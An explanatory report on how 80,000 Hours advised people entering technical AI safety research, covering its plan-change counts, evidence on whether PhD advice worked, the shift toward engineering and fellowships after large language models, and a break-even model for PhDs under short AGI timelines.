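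In a 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez advised people facing such decisions to look for a "decision boundary", the point at which they would change their mind. Someone wondering whether to work on AI could ask what chance of transformative progress within ten years, such as 1% or 10%, would make it worthwhile. He also recommended writing down what fast and slow progress would look like in five years, so that they could later check which had happened. To decide what to learn, he suggested asking an expert what to study for the next three months, then going back and asking again.

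The same method would have worked for the PhD. Suppose our student had decided in 2017 to skip it if there was at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years. The decision would then have depended on which survey they chose. The machine learning researchers whom AI Impacts asked for a probability gave a median of 1% within ten years, so the student should have applied for the PhD. The computer scientists in Wiblin's profile gave more than 10% by 2024, which would have meant going straight to work.

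## Did people follow the advice, and what became of them?

Some people told 80,000 Hours that they had gone to graduate school because of it. In December 2017 it knew of more than 15 who were there to prepare for technical AI safety research. It is much harder to find out how many of them finished, or how many now work on safety. 80,000 Hours published a lot about its own results, but it mainly tried to measure its impact across all fields, and it changed its method before most of these students could have completed a PhD.

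### How 80,000 Hours counted its results

80,000 Hours measured its impact in *plan changes*. According to its *Annual review December 2017*, staff recorded one when someone reported switching career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expecting to do more good as a result. Staff then rated the change by how much extra good they thought it would do. Switching to a different graduate programme or pledging to give away 10% of income might score 1 or less, while entering a priority path such as AI safety research might score 10. In 2017 staff added ratings of 100 and 1,000 for a few changes they considered far more valuable, and in 2018 they began recording cases in which 80,000 Hours had made someone's career worse.

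These are the totals that 80,000 Hours gave at the end of 2018, leaving out the smallest changes:

| Rating | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Total since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 653 | 632 | 487 | 1,986 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 | 133 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

80,000 Hours weighted each change by its rating, which gave a total of about 6,000 points. One person accounts for about a sixth of that total. In 2017 staff valued that person's change at $20 million in donations, but thought the value could be anywhere from $700,000 to $60 million. The weighted total is therefore not much use for judging the advice on AI, and the number of people who took each path is more informative.

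### How many went to graduate school

After publishing its career review of AI safety research in December 2015, 80,000 Hours (2016) identified 46 people who wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of the organisation. All had studied a relevant technical subject and were concerned about risks to humanity's survival. Staff found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. A year later, one of the 46 had taken a job at a leading AI company and another at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

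Most of the 46 had changed their intentions but not yet their jobs. Of the 32 changes that 80,000 Hours had rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, two were into AI safety research, one was into graduate study in machine learning, and 16 were into jobs at effective altruist organisations. In a random sample of 30 changes rated 1 in 2016, two people intended to do a PhD in economics or machine learning. If the sample was typical, a little over 40 people had that intention in 2016, but the sample is so small that the true number could be under ten or over a hundred. 80,000 Hours did not count the two subjects separately.

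In 2017 technical AI safety became 80,000 Hours' largest focus. Over half of the people who changed their plans towards it had similar stories. They were in their early to mid-20s, had a quantitative degree and had come across effective altruism without being active in it. They found 80,000 Hours' articles on AI safety more concrete about what to do next than anything else they had read, and applied for coaching. Their coach discussed whether the work suited them, recommended reading such as Leike's syllabus, and introduced them to researchers.

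The figure of more than 15 people in graduate school comes from this period. Some were in leading research groups, such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. One had published a paper on AI safety and three more were working on theirs. Fifteen people is a tiny share of the website's roughly 160,000 monthly visitors, but it is a lot relative to the size of the field, which Wiblin estimated at fewer than 100 people.

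The count covers graduate school, which includes master's degrees as well as PhDs. Few of these people can have been following Batty's review of the machine learning PhD. American programmes usually take applications around December for the following autumn, so most students who had enrolled by the end of 2017 must have applied before the review came out that June. They were more likely acting on the articles of 2015 and 2016, or on coaching.

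The review's readers would have applied at the end of 2017 or later. At the end of that year, 80,000 Hours estimated that 30% of the people whose large plan changes it counted had not yet passed a major milestone. Most of them had applied to a graduate programme but had no offer. Another 30% were still building career capital, for example as graduate students, and 40% had started to have an impact, down from 72% in 2016. 80,000 Hours attributed the fall to more people going into research, where it takes longer to have an impact.

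The advice continued to attract people like this. 80,000 Hours said that in 2018 a typical applicant of the kind it most wanted to advise had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read its material on AI safety and wanted help getting into a relevant graduate programme. That year 3,800 people joined the waiting list for advice and 217 received it.

After that, the published figures are less useful for this question. In 2020, 80,000 Hours reported 11 net new "top plan changes" and 188 smaller ones under a new system, but the summary does not divide them by field. Staff thought they had caused fewer changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. Their best guess was that rapid growth from 2015 to 2017 had brought in many new people who were ready to change their plans. The summary of the next review (80,000 Hours, 2023) reports that people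 spent twice as long listening to the podcast in 2022 as in 2020, which shows that more people wanted the advice but not whether it worked.

### Two people who changed their plans

Frances Ding was studying biology and computer science at Harvard and expected to go to medical school. She told 80,000 Hours that the organisation had made her question how much difference she would make as one of many doctors with almost the same training. Its articles, a workshop and coaching persuaded her that her skills suited work on AI safety, and people at Harvard, including her professors, told her that this was a practical career. By December 2016 a machine learning programme at Cambridge had accepted her, but she did not yet know if she would get funding. She had also applied to a neuroscience team in London.

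Nick Robinson, who had studied philosophy at Cambridge, read 80,000 Hours' career review of data science, taught himself the subject with online courses and got a job at the start-up ASI Data Science. He was considering a PhD in AI, but thought he could probably learn most of the same skills elsewhere. He and his colleagues were building a programme to train graduates as safety researchers faster.

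80,000 Hours chose both stories as examples of its success, and both end in 2016, before anyone could know how the decision had turned out. Ding's account at least shows that the advice could change a career completely. But it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the coaching, because she had first heard of effective altruism from a student group and taken more quantitative courses as a result.

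### How much of this did the advice cause?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at 80,000 Hours' largest donor, Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, some of them said the organisation had played a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours then adopted a stricter standard, and five changes formerly rated 100 or more failed to meet it. The organisation had recorded only 21 changes with that rating by the end of 2018.

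80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019, and said it had been too ready to believe it could easily cause career changes. People who already had ties to effective altruism were especially likely to have changed careers anyway, because others in the movement were also encouraging them.

Cotra's correction applies to the top changes and may be too large or too small for the graduate students. But there are good reasons to be cautious about their cases too. They were telling an organisation that had helped them how much it had helped, and staff had selected them. In September 2017, 225 people applied for coaching and staff picked the 43 they most wanted to coach, partly because these had the best chance of entering a priority path. Many applicants of that quality would have done well without a coach.

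Machine learning was also booming, so a mathematically able student interested in AI had plenty of reasons to apply for a PhD without hearing of 80,000 Hours. The advice may have affected what such students chose to work on more than whether they enrolled. If so, measuring its main effect would require counting the students who switched their research to safety because of it, rather than everyone in graduate school.

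80,000 Hours tried to allow for all this. In its 2018 review, it reduced the credit it took for a change according to how likely the person was to have made it anyway, or to have made it a few years later. The reduction could be 20% or less, or 80% or more, so the answer depends more on this judgement than on the number of people counted. For a group of 15 students, a 20% reduction leaves the equivalent of 12 who changed course because of the advice, and an 80% reduction leaves three.

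80,000 Hours could have measured the effect of its coaching with a comparison group. In 2018 it had more strong applicants than it could advise. If staff had chosen among them at random and followed up with everyone a few years later, they could have compared the careers of the people they advised with the careers of equally strong applicants they didn't. This would not have measured the effect of the articles and podcast, which anyone could use.

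### What the surveys can add

Surveys run by other organisations avoid some of these problems. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked people in effective altruism what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact. The 80,000 Hours website came second, named by 37.1% of respondents, just behind personal contacts at 38.7%. The podcast, counted separately, was named by 20.6%. This is strong evidence that members of the movement valued the advice. But respondents judged their own impact, worked on many different problems and had stayed involved enough to answer the survey.

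Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, ran a more detailed survey that autumn. About 200 people took part, all by invitation, and most were already involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future (Rose, 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). They answered several differently worded questions about what had led them to that work, and the survey took a typical respondent about three hours. Their answers are probably more considered than a box ticked at the end of a coaching form. But the foundation chose people who were already doing promising work or seemed likely to, so it would have heard from few who trained for years and then found no job. The foundation also funded 80,000 Hours, whose leaders were among those who gave feedback on the survey's design.

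80,000 Hours surveyed its users again in 2022. Of the 1,021 respondents who said it had increased their impact, 266 had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. The 266 can therefore include people who thought they were 70% likely to have made the same change anyway. They also come from every problem area, not only AI safety.

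### Complaints, and how 80,000 Hours replied

In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours said it might be doing harm by encouraging people to pursue overly competitive options, giving AI safety research as the example, and that these people might burn out or become disillusioned. It tried to prevent this by stating who was suited to the work, advising people to test themselves before committing, and recommending skills that would also be useful elsewhere. It argued that someone who took a master's degree in machine learning as a test and then gave up on safety would still be in a good position. That is convincing for a one- or two-year master's, but less so for someone who drops out of a PhD in the fourth year.

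Readers also got the impression that 80,000 Hours cared about almost nothing except AI. In November 2019 someone wrote on the EA Forum that its one narrow aim was to recruit people for AI safety. A few months later, staff member Brenton Mayer informally polled several people highly involved in effective altruism. They overestimated how highly 80,000 Hours staff valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours accepted the blame for this. It had since published broader lists of problems and careers, but had decided against announcing that most people in the movement should not work on AI, because an earlier article on earning to give had changed readers' views much more than staff intended and they feared the same would happen again.

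The misunderstanding matters for the PhD because 80,000 Hours wanted readers to weigh personal fit heavily. A reader who thought AI was several times more important than the staff did would accept a much worse fit to work on it. In 2017 staff had already noticed that people sometimes gave too much weight to the specific careers 80,000 Hours suggested and too little to whether the work suited them.

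Another worry was that the training could do harm. A third-year student of mathematics and computer science at a top American university asked 80,000 Hours' staff online whether to do a PhD in AI or take a job in quantitative finance. The student thought the finance job could fund over $1 million in donations within five to ten years. The PhD seemed more exciting, but getting in would probably take a gap year and more papers, and the student feared burning out. The student also listed the risk that AI research outside safety might do as much harm as good. Leike had told podcast listeners not to worry much about such harm while they were building their skills.

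An incident in biology suggests that the student was right. Before 2019, an 80,000 Hours adviser was too relaxed about the risks of certain biological research. The person being advised published some of this research to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might help others develop dangerous technologies. A machine learning student takes a similar risk by publishing work that makes AI more capable to qualify for a safety job later. 80,000 Hours reported the biology case itself, but there are probably many others it never heard about, because people who regret a career decision have little reason to tell the organisation that recommended it. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded only five negative plan changes, and its staff thought they had missed a lot of them.

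## How did the advice on entering technical research change after large language models arrived?

In late 2021, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, 80,000 Hours still told readers that the usual first step into technical safety research was a machine learning PhD. Todd (2021) gave this advice in *AI Safety researcher career review*, a short article he posted on the EA Forum on 23 November. He thought machine learning systems powerful enough to transform society might appear "in the next few decades", and he did not mention GPT-3. Someone must have edited the article later, because it recommends a guide that did not exist until 2022.

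That guide was Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). *Alignment* is the part of safety research that tries to stop AI systems from pursuing aims their designers did not intend. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at 80,000 Hours, then wrote a full career review, *AI safety technical research career review* (2023), which drew heavily on Rogers-Smith. According to 80,000 Hours' archive, the review first appeared in June 2023 and was updated in August 2024. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a list of the links its advisers most often recommended.

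A few practitioners influenced most of this advice, so where the documents agree, they mostly reflect the views of one small circle. Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, supplied material for Rogers-Smith's guide and later reviewed Hilton's article. Andy Jones of Anthropic gave feedback on the guide, which quotes his 2021 post on engineers, and Hilton used the same post. Hilton, like Batty, was a generalist. He had worked for the British government and done some research in economics and physics before joining 80,000 Hours.

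### Whether to do a PhD

Todd's case for the PhD depended on who was hiring. He said that academic centres and DeepMind would probably require one for research roles, and that they offered a large share of the best positions. People who gave up on safety could still use the degree in AI policy or applied AI, or to earn to give. Engineers did not need it and could take a master's degree or train in industry. But none of Todd's three examples of people on this path, Olsson, Ziegler and Olah, had completed a PhD, which he called the usual step. Two had left one and the third had no degree.

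Todd divided the jobs into research and engineering. Rogers-Smith, adapting an account by Shah, divided them by what the employer expects. A *research lead* adds value mainly by choosing good projects and directing them, and a *research contributor* mainly by carrying out projects quickly, though each needs some of the other's skill. DeepMind's job titles matched this split. It expected research scientists to lead projects and required them to have a PhD. Research engineers did not need one, and could still lead a project if they persuaded their manager and colleagues that it was worthwhile. Some other laboratories used the title "member of technical staff" for both.

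Rogers-Smith used the distinction mainly because most research leads had PhDs, even at organisations that did not require one. He thought this was because a PhD teaches research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. Another explanation is that in 2017 and 2018 the laboratories usually wanted research leads to have a PhD, so most people who had become leads by 2022 would have had one whether or not it had taught them much. Rogers-Smith also wrote that he could name ten people without PhDs who were leading research in April 2022 and clearly deserved funding. Ten is a fair number of exceptions in a field of perhaps 300 people, most of whom were not leads. He added that several of the ten might do much better work in five years if they took the degree.

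Rogers-Smith thought people disagreed widely about PhDs mainly because they disagreed about how well a PhD trains research taste. He gave readers questions to help them decide. He thought someone who mainly wanted to write software should not do a PhD, and someone who could get better mentorship in an industry job probably shouldn't either. A PhD looked better if the student could do work that was useful for alignment, and worse if the university had few other topics to switch to. He also asked whether readers would feel a lot better earning an engineer's salary of $100,000 or more. He thought people with depression, anxiety or ADHD would find research much harder and should be very careful to choose a supportive supervisor.

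He advised people who could not decide between research and engineering to do research first. Publications and references matter most for PhD applications and also look good to companies hiring engineers, whereas engineering experience helps less with getting into a PhD.

In the full review, Hilton called a PhD "practically the default" for future research leads, because students practise setting and carrying out their own research agenda. He also said that many technical research jobs did not require one. Contributors could work their way up to leading research, and at some large laboratories the boundary between the two roles was blurring. He suggested that readers think about four things:

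- **Their long-term aim.** People who wanted to lead research had more reason to do a PhD than people who mainly wanted to contribute. Anyone unsure could try a project, an internship or a job as a research assistant.
- **The topic.** Students easily get tied to a topic they have little confidence in. A topic that seemed useful for safety was probably better for the student's career, other things being equal, and the research might do some good in itself.
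- **Mentorship.** Some people would learn much more in an industry job than in a PhD, and others the reverse. Applicants should put frank questions to a supervisor's current or former students.
- **The working environment.** PhD students work alone for long periods with very little feedback, which some people like and others find extremely difficult.

Most of this was already in the 2017 review, but the advice on research topics was newer. In 2016 Leike had told students to become competent in machine learning first and turn to safety perhaps in the last year or two of the degree. By 2023 several university groups were working on safety, so Hilton could suggest that students start on it straight away.

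Hilton also argued that the choice did not depend much on when advanced AI would arrive. He thought AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s, but he considered personal fit more important than avoiding a few years' delay. He added that the date was very uncertain, that students could do useful research during the PhD, and that it would be "relatively easy to drop out" if AI turned out to be closer than they had thought. Batty had warned that students who drop out lose most of the value of the degree, and 80,000 Hours has not reconciled the two pages.

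Meanwhile, getting into a PhD had become harder. Batty had wanted applicants to have one or two publications, or at least a completed paper. Rogers-Smith and Hilton both thought an applicant to a top-20 programme would need roughly two publications: a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS. (Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a conference that accept less finished work.) Rogers-Smith pointed out that it takes some luck to publish both before the fourth year of university. Hilton thought applicants might well need to spend a year or two as research assistants first. If the PhD then takes four to six years, they can't apply for jobs that require one until five to eight years after their first degree.

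### Who could apply at once

Hilton's summary contains three quick tests of whether a reader might suit the work. They depend on the difference between empirical researchers, who experiment on existing AI systems, and theoretical researchers, who use mathematics and careful argument to study how future systems might behave. The table shows each test with its more detailed version from the body of the review.

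| Quick test | What it suggested | More detailed test |
|---|---|---|
| Is already a strong software engineer | Could apply for empirical contributor jobs now | Can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours |
| Could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD | On track to become a research lead | Has roughly the two papers described above |
| Is very strong in mathematics or theoretical computer science | Probably a good fit for theoretical research | Could have got into a top-10 PhD in either subject by aiming for it as an undergraduate |

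Of the three groups, only the engineers could apply immediately. A machine learning background helped, but they did not need one. Todd had been more cautious in the 2021 article, where he thought that engineers from highly competitive technology companies might be able to train for a research position, or could otherwise take an engineering one.

The second test is not entirely clear. Someone with the two papers has a decent chance at a top-20 programme, but Rogers-Smith said that the standard was higher for the top ten. A reader could therefore pass the detailed test without passing the quick one.

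The test for engineers came from DeepMind, which had said it would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a paper in this way and shared its interests. Three hundred hours is about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. Rogers-Smith collected similar statements from other employers. A staff member at Redwood Research said that anyone who could implement a transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3, should probably already be talking to Redwood. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research nonprofit, was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creativity, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, experience designing algorithms or proving theorems, and evidence of having thought a lot about alignment.

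These employers asked what people could do, and none mentioned a degree in its test. Hilton therefore advised readers to publish the code from their replications or blog about them, and to get feedback before spending more than about 100 hours on one. Rogers-Smith said that some large companies, including Google Brain and Facebook, also wanted high grades and skill at standard programming puzzles, and that a master's degree helped.

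Hilton also used Jones's test of whether someone could add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. In one place he made it harder by specifying a "complex" feature and a "very serious" bug. He left out Rogers-Smith's caveat that the test described people whom Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in their first week. Someone who failed the test might still reach that level later, but Hilton's review could easily have led them to conclude that they were unsuited to the work.

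Being able to apply also didn't guarantee a job. Todd had written that the field mainly needed more people who could use its money to do research. Hilton still thought the field strongly needed researchers and engineers, but he listed a shortage of managers as one reason jobs were hard to get. If he was right, each team could take on only as many contributors as its leads had time to direct, and one more good lead could create openings for several other people. This helps explain why Hilton thought lead roles probably had more impact in general, even though he told strong engineers to apply at once.

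The current review's evidence on what safety teams hire for now is rather old. 80,000 Hours still uses the tests from Jones's 2021 post and from DeepMind, which Rogers-Smith was already quoting in 2022, and cites no survey of employers. Anthropic's undated page for applicants suggests that the company hires many people from other fields, but the page covers all technical staff and doesn't show what people on the safety teams in particular want.

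### What to study

In 2016, Leike thought reinforcement learning was the most promising approach, and in 2018 Ziegler practised it to prepare for OpenAI. In 2022, Rogers-Smith put language models at the top of his list of exercises. An easier exercise was to train a small version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, using existing code. Harder ones were to write your own transformer or to reproduce a 2019 paper, with Ziegler as first author, on training language models with human feedback.

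Rogers-Smith still listed reinforcement learning exercises, including deep Q-learning, which Amodei had suggested as a test in 2017, but told readers he probably wouldn't start with them. He noted that several papers discuss how hard reinforcement learning results are to replicate, a difficulty Ziegler had experienced himself.

Hilton still recommended reinforcement learning in 2023, along with language processing, and transformers in particular. The two subjects had become closely connected, because researchers were using reinforcement learning to train language models on human preferences. A student who had specialised in reinforcement learning in 2017 therefore still had a relevant skill, but would also have needed to learn about language models.

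The 80,000 Hours list from 2025 includes general courses on deep learning and courses on alignment, but none devoted to reinforcement learning. Readers can then look for a project. The list links to over 100 project ideas on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and more than 45 in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Readers can also join a hackathon, a weekend-style research competition, or write a test task for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Through these projects, beginners can do something close to the job itself and produce work to show an employer.

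Later advisers expected less mathematics, at least for empirical work. Leike had favoured theory over applied courses, whereas Hilton thought mathematics was generally much less important than programming and practical machine learning. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI governance at OpenAI, goes further in *AGI safety career advice*, which is on the 2025 list. He thinks people can start deep learning research with first-year university mathematics and learn the rest as they go, though they need to be able to code. Theoretical researchers still needed to be excellent mathematicians, and there were far fewer jobs for them. In May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation that hired theoretical contributors.

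The documents are less specific about how long this takes. Hilton had seen exceptionally talented people move into safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warned that others might need several years. He thought the best training was usually a job, first as a software engineer and then as a machine learning engineer, ideally at a leading AI company. People who train this way earn a proper salary, unlike PhD students, but they may spend those years making AI more capable.

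Hilton considered the risk of doing harm the most important downside of the career, and told readers to look into it before taking such a job. Leike had told podcast listeners in 2018 that people worried too much about this. Rogers-Smith had the related concern that people would build skills for a couple of years and then never switch to the most valuable safety work, because it is easy for people to convince themselves that their current job is helping.

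### Fellowships and other short programmes

The biggest practical change was the growth of short training programmes. In 2016 Leike pointed to Google's residency in deep learning. By 2022 Rogers-Smith was recommending Redwood's bootcamp for engineers, a seminar course on the basics of AI safety, and the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs participants with an experienced researcher. The 2025 list has ten programmes, including MATS, the Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship, Constellation's Astra Fellowship, and ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs.

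These programmes are much shorter than a degree. According to CAIAC's *Technical Resources*, a list for people starting technical careers in AI, MATS lasts ten weeks, the Pivotal Fellowship nine and the ERA fellowship in Cambridge eight. A PhD of four to six years is 20 to 30 times as long as MATS. 80,000 Hours says the programmes offer mentorship, funding and access to active researchers, which are also reasons students do PhDs. Rogers-Smith thought mentorship from a great researcher and research practice in a good environment mattered most for becoming a good research lead. He said people usually found these in a PhD and sometimes in industry.

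A fellow gets the same kind of help as a PhD student but far less of it. Olah had said that researchers develop taste slowly, by finishing projects. A fellow might finish one project in ten weeks, while a PhD student commonly writes several papers. A fellowship seems a good way to learn techniques, test one's interest and meet possible employers, but it is unlikely to teach someone to run a research programme. It could also help someone decide whether to do a PhD, and would be quicker than starting one and leaving.

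Training programmes have changed with the field. In 2022 Rogers-Smith suggested MATS as a way to absorb the ideas of a *conceptual* researcher, who works on alignment mainly by reasoning about how future systems might behave. According to the current 80,000 Hours review, MATS mentors focus mainly on empirical research. Ngo recommends structured training, through the Redwood bootcamp and ARENA, before replicating papers, which was the main exercise in Olsson's 2018 guide.

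Fellowship places are limited. The EA Forum user ojorgensen wrote in *ojorgensen's Shortform* that a shortage of mentors' time held back the main programmes, so many people who could do useful work would have to train more independently. Hilton saw the same problem in the job market, since the experienced researchers who mentor fellows could otherwise be directing staff. Redwood's bootcamp had already turned away most of its applicants in 2021. 80,000 Hours gives no acceptance rates for the ten programmes on its list and does not say how many fellows later found safety jobs. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether a fellowship is a better choice than a PhD, though they would lose much less time if the fellowship didn't work out.

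The advice also still includes university options. The 2025 list includes a fellowship and internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as Gleave's advice on whether to do a PhD and Lewis Hammond's on doing one in AI safety. But the list itself does not recommend getting a doctorate.

### Why the advice changed

80,000 Hours does not explain in the review why Hilton's advice differs from Batty's. The advice probably changed mainly because research on large models needed different people. Rogers-Smith wrote that the boundary between researchers and engineers was dissolving at places like Anthropic and OpenAI. He said this was because these organizations cared less about a PhD as a signal of ability, and because their research relied more on engineering, especially making models larger, than on finding new research directions. Jones, who worked at Anthropic, had already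 made much the same argument.

The advice did not change immediately after large language models arrived. More than a year after GPT-3, Todd still presented the PhD as the usual start. 80,000 Hours' main review did not include the new advice until 2023, when Hilton replaced the older account with one that drew on a guide by someone outside the organisation. The advice may have changed partly because 80,000 Hours had better sources.

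More employers were hiring, too. Todd recommended ten organisations in 2021, while the current review names 21 (ten that do empirical work, three that concentrate on theory and eight university groups). The additions include METR, Apollo Research, FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and the British government's AI Security Institute. The comparison is rough because the two lists had somewhat different purposes. Todd's main argument for the PhD was that a large share of the best positions were at academic centres and DeepMind, which wanted applicants to have one. Good research jobs elsewhere that didn't require a doctorate weakened this argument.

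The field had probably grown as well. Wiblin put it at fewer than 100 people in 2017, and Hilton estimated about 300 for 2022. Hilton's 90% confidence interval ran from 76 to 536 full-time workers, so on his figures the field could have grown more than fivefold or hardly at all.

Experience with engineers seems to have mattered less. Hilton mentions the 2018 interview with Olsson and Ziegler in the PhD section of his review. In 2021, Todd used their stories as examples but still recommended the PhD as the first step. Their success had already shown that people could skip the degree, but the number of jobs for those who did changed afterwards.

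### The older pages are still online

80,000 Hours has not withdrawn the 2017 review of the machine learning PhD. In September 2025 its topic page on technical safety research still listed the review among five "selected highlights", all from 2016 to 2018. Hilton's review appeared further down, in a list of everything on the subject. A later version of the page, with entries up to December 2025, has only the full list.

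In his newer review, Hilton calls the 2017 one "less up-to-date" and "outdated", but 80,000 Hours put no such warning on the 2017 page. Someone who finds that page through a search engine will read that research positions in academia or industry require a PhD, whereas Hilton writes that many research roles do not.

Hilton's review is also becoming dated. 80,000 Hours has updated the names of some organisations and now says that its estimate of 300 people dates from 2022. But the review still gives salary figures from 2020 and describes OpenAI as the company known for language models like GPT-4. The main passages on PhDs, including the claim that the decision doesn't depend much on timelines, have not changed since 2023.

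## Is a PhD still worth starting if advanced AI may arrive within a decade?

80,000 Hours now expects advanced AI much sooner than it did when it first recommended the machine learning PhD, but it has not advised readers against starting one. On 20 March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced that it would concentrate on helping people prepare for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks). In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) thought it plausible that the leading AI companies would develop AGI by 2030.

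80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016, so the announcement mainly changed how staff spent their time. They would write almost nothing new on problems unrelated to AGI, though the old articles would stay online. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), in the version on the organisation's own website, says AGI might come much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Benjamin Todd said in 2026 that ten years before, "we thought timelines were much longer". Although these are recollections, they are better evidence of what staff believed when they recommended the PhD than anything in the career reviews of the time.

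After January 2026, 80,000 Hours moved its date slightly later, from "by 2030" to "within the next decade". Its staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but they give neither period more than a 50% chance. An American who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 and takes six years will graduate in 2033, in the middle of the more likely period.

The announcement also suggests that readers check whether their plans fit their best guess about timelines, and consider choosing work that has an impact sooner. This is hard to reconcile with Hilton's claim that the choice to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines. Personal fit may still matter more than a few years' delay, but Hilton's claim gets weaker as the expected date gets closer. He was writing in 2023 about AI that might transform society by the end of the 2030s. Someone who graduates in 2033 would have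 about six years to work before 2039, and none if AGI comes in 2033.

### What Todd advises now

Todd's rewritten book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out in May 2026. Jon Krohn, who interviewed him for SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, summarised it as warning against both over-preparing and acting too early. Todd explained the tension between the two in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May. He described three scenarios:

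| Scenario | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years | AGI perhaps in 2028–2030 |
| Medium | Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay this | An automated AI researcher in the early 2030s |
| Slow | Present methods run out and more computing power becomes too expensive | A plateau of perhaps several decades |

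Some people think everyone should plan for the fast scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and the fewest people would be working on the problem, so each person's work would count for more. If AGI then took longer, they could change their plans. The counterargument is that a new university student can do very little by 2029. Todd thought that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. He roughly averaged the two views and concluded that people should plan for AGI to arrive somewhat later than in the fast scenario. Younger people should generally lean towards the medium scenario, while people with established careers can concentrate on the fast one.

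Todd said that the best year to aim for is where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling value of each extra person's help. More exactly, it is the year when the product of the two is highest, which comes when ability stops growing faster than the value of extra help shrinks. In the SuperDataScience interview he guessed that about 1,000 people do technical AI safety research and that the number grows by 30 or 40% a year. If the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the size of the field, as in 80,000 Hours' ranking method, a person's ability has to grow faster than the field for preparation to be worthwhile. A tenfold gain over ten years is about 26% a year, which is slightly too slow, while a hundredfold gain is about 58% a year, which is easily fast enough. All these inputs are guesses, so the calculation mostly shows how much depends on whether ten years of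 preparation multiplies someone's influence by 10 or by 100.

Todd's example is also of someone who spent those ten years in a job. People can build career capital by working, so a good argument for building it doesn't by itself justify doing a PhD.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd described how people move into AI safety within months, and PhDs did not come up. People take a short course to learn the main problems and organisations, decide what kind of work might suit them, and talk to as many people in the field as they can. He suggested asking those people what to do next to be in the best position for a particular job in three months. Then they apply for jobs and fellowships and, if they have time, complete a project they can show to employers. The EA Forum summary of the interview links to "How to get into AI safety in 3 months", a guide by the 80,000 Hours adviser Matt Beard.

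Todd told 80,000 Hours that many of the jobs were very competitive, and that people who got no offers could spend one or two years learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or elsewhere, then try again. Even this fallback is much shorter than a PhD. However, his three-month plan covers operations, communications and policy as well as research. An experienced accountant may be able to start work at a safety organisation almost at once, but someone is much less likely to learn to lead a research project in three months.

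### A break-even model

In this illustrative model, which neither 80,000 Hours nor anyone else has published, a student graduates in summer 2027 and can either start a PhD that autumn or try to go straight into safety work. Advanced AI arrives *T* years later, and nothing the student does after that counts. A year of work by someone who went straight in counts as one unit.

Someone who takes *d* years to get a job does *T* − *d* units of work. A PhD takes *D* years, during which the student works at a fraction *f* of the direct entrant's rate, and afterwards at *m* times that rate. The total is *fD* + *m*(*T* − *D*), provided that the student finishes before AI arrives. The two routes give the same amount of work when

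*T* = ((*m* − *f*)*D* − *d*) ÷ (*m* − 1)

Suppose that it takes a year to find a job and that PhD students do 0.3 units of useful safety research a year. The table gives the break-even point for a six-year American degree and a four-year British one. If AI arrives later than the break-even point, the PhD is better.

| Productivity after the PhD | Six-year PhD | Four-year PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12.4 years (early 2040) | 7.6 years (spring 2035) |
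| 2 times | 9.2 years (late 2036) | 5.8 years (mid-2033) |
| 3 times | 7.6 years (spring 2035) | 4.9 years (August 2032) |

The length of the degree matters about as much as how much the student learns. A four-year PhD that makes someone 1.5 times as productive takes as long to break even as a six-year PhD that makes them three times as productive. A British programme may require a master's degree first, which would remove part of the advantage of a shorter PhD.

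### What current forecasts imply

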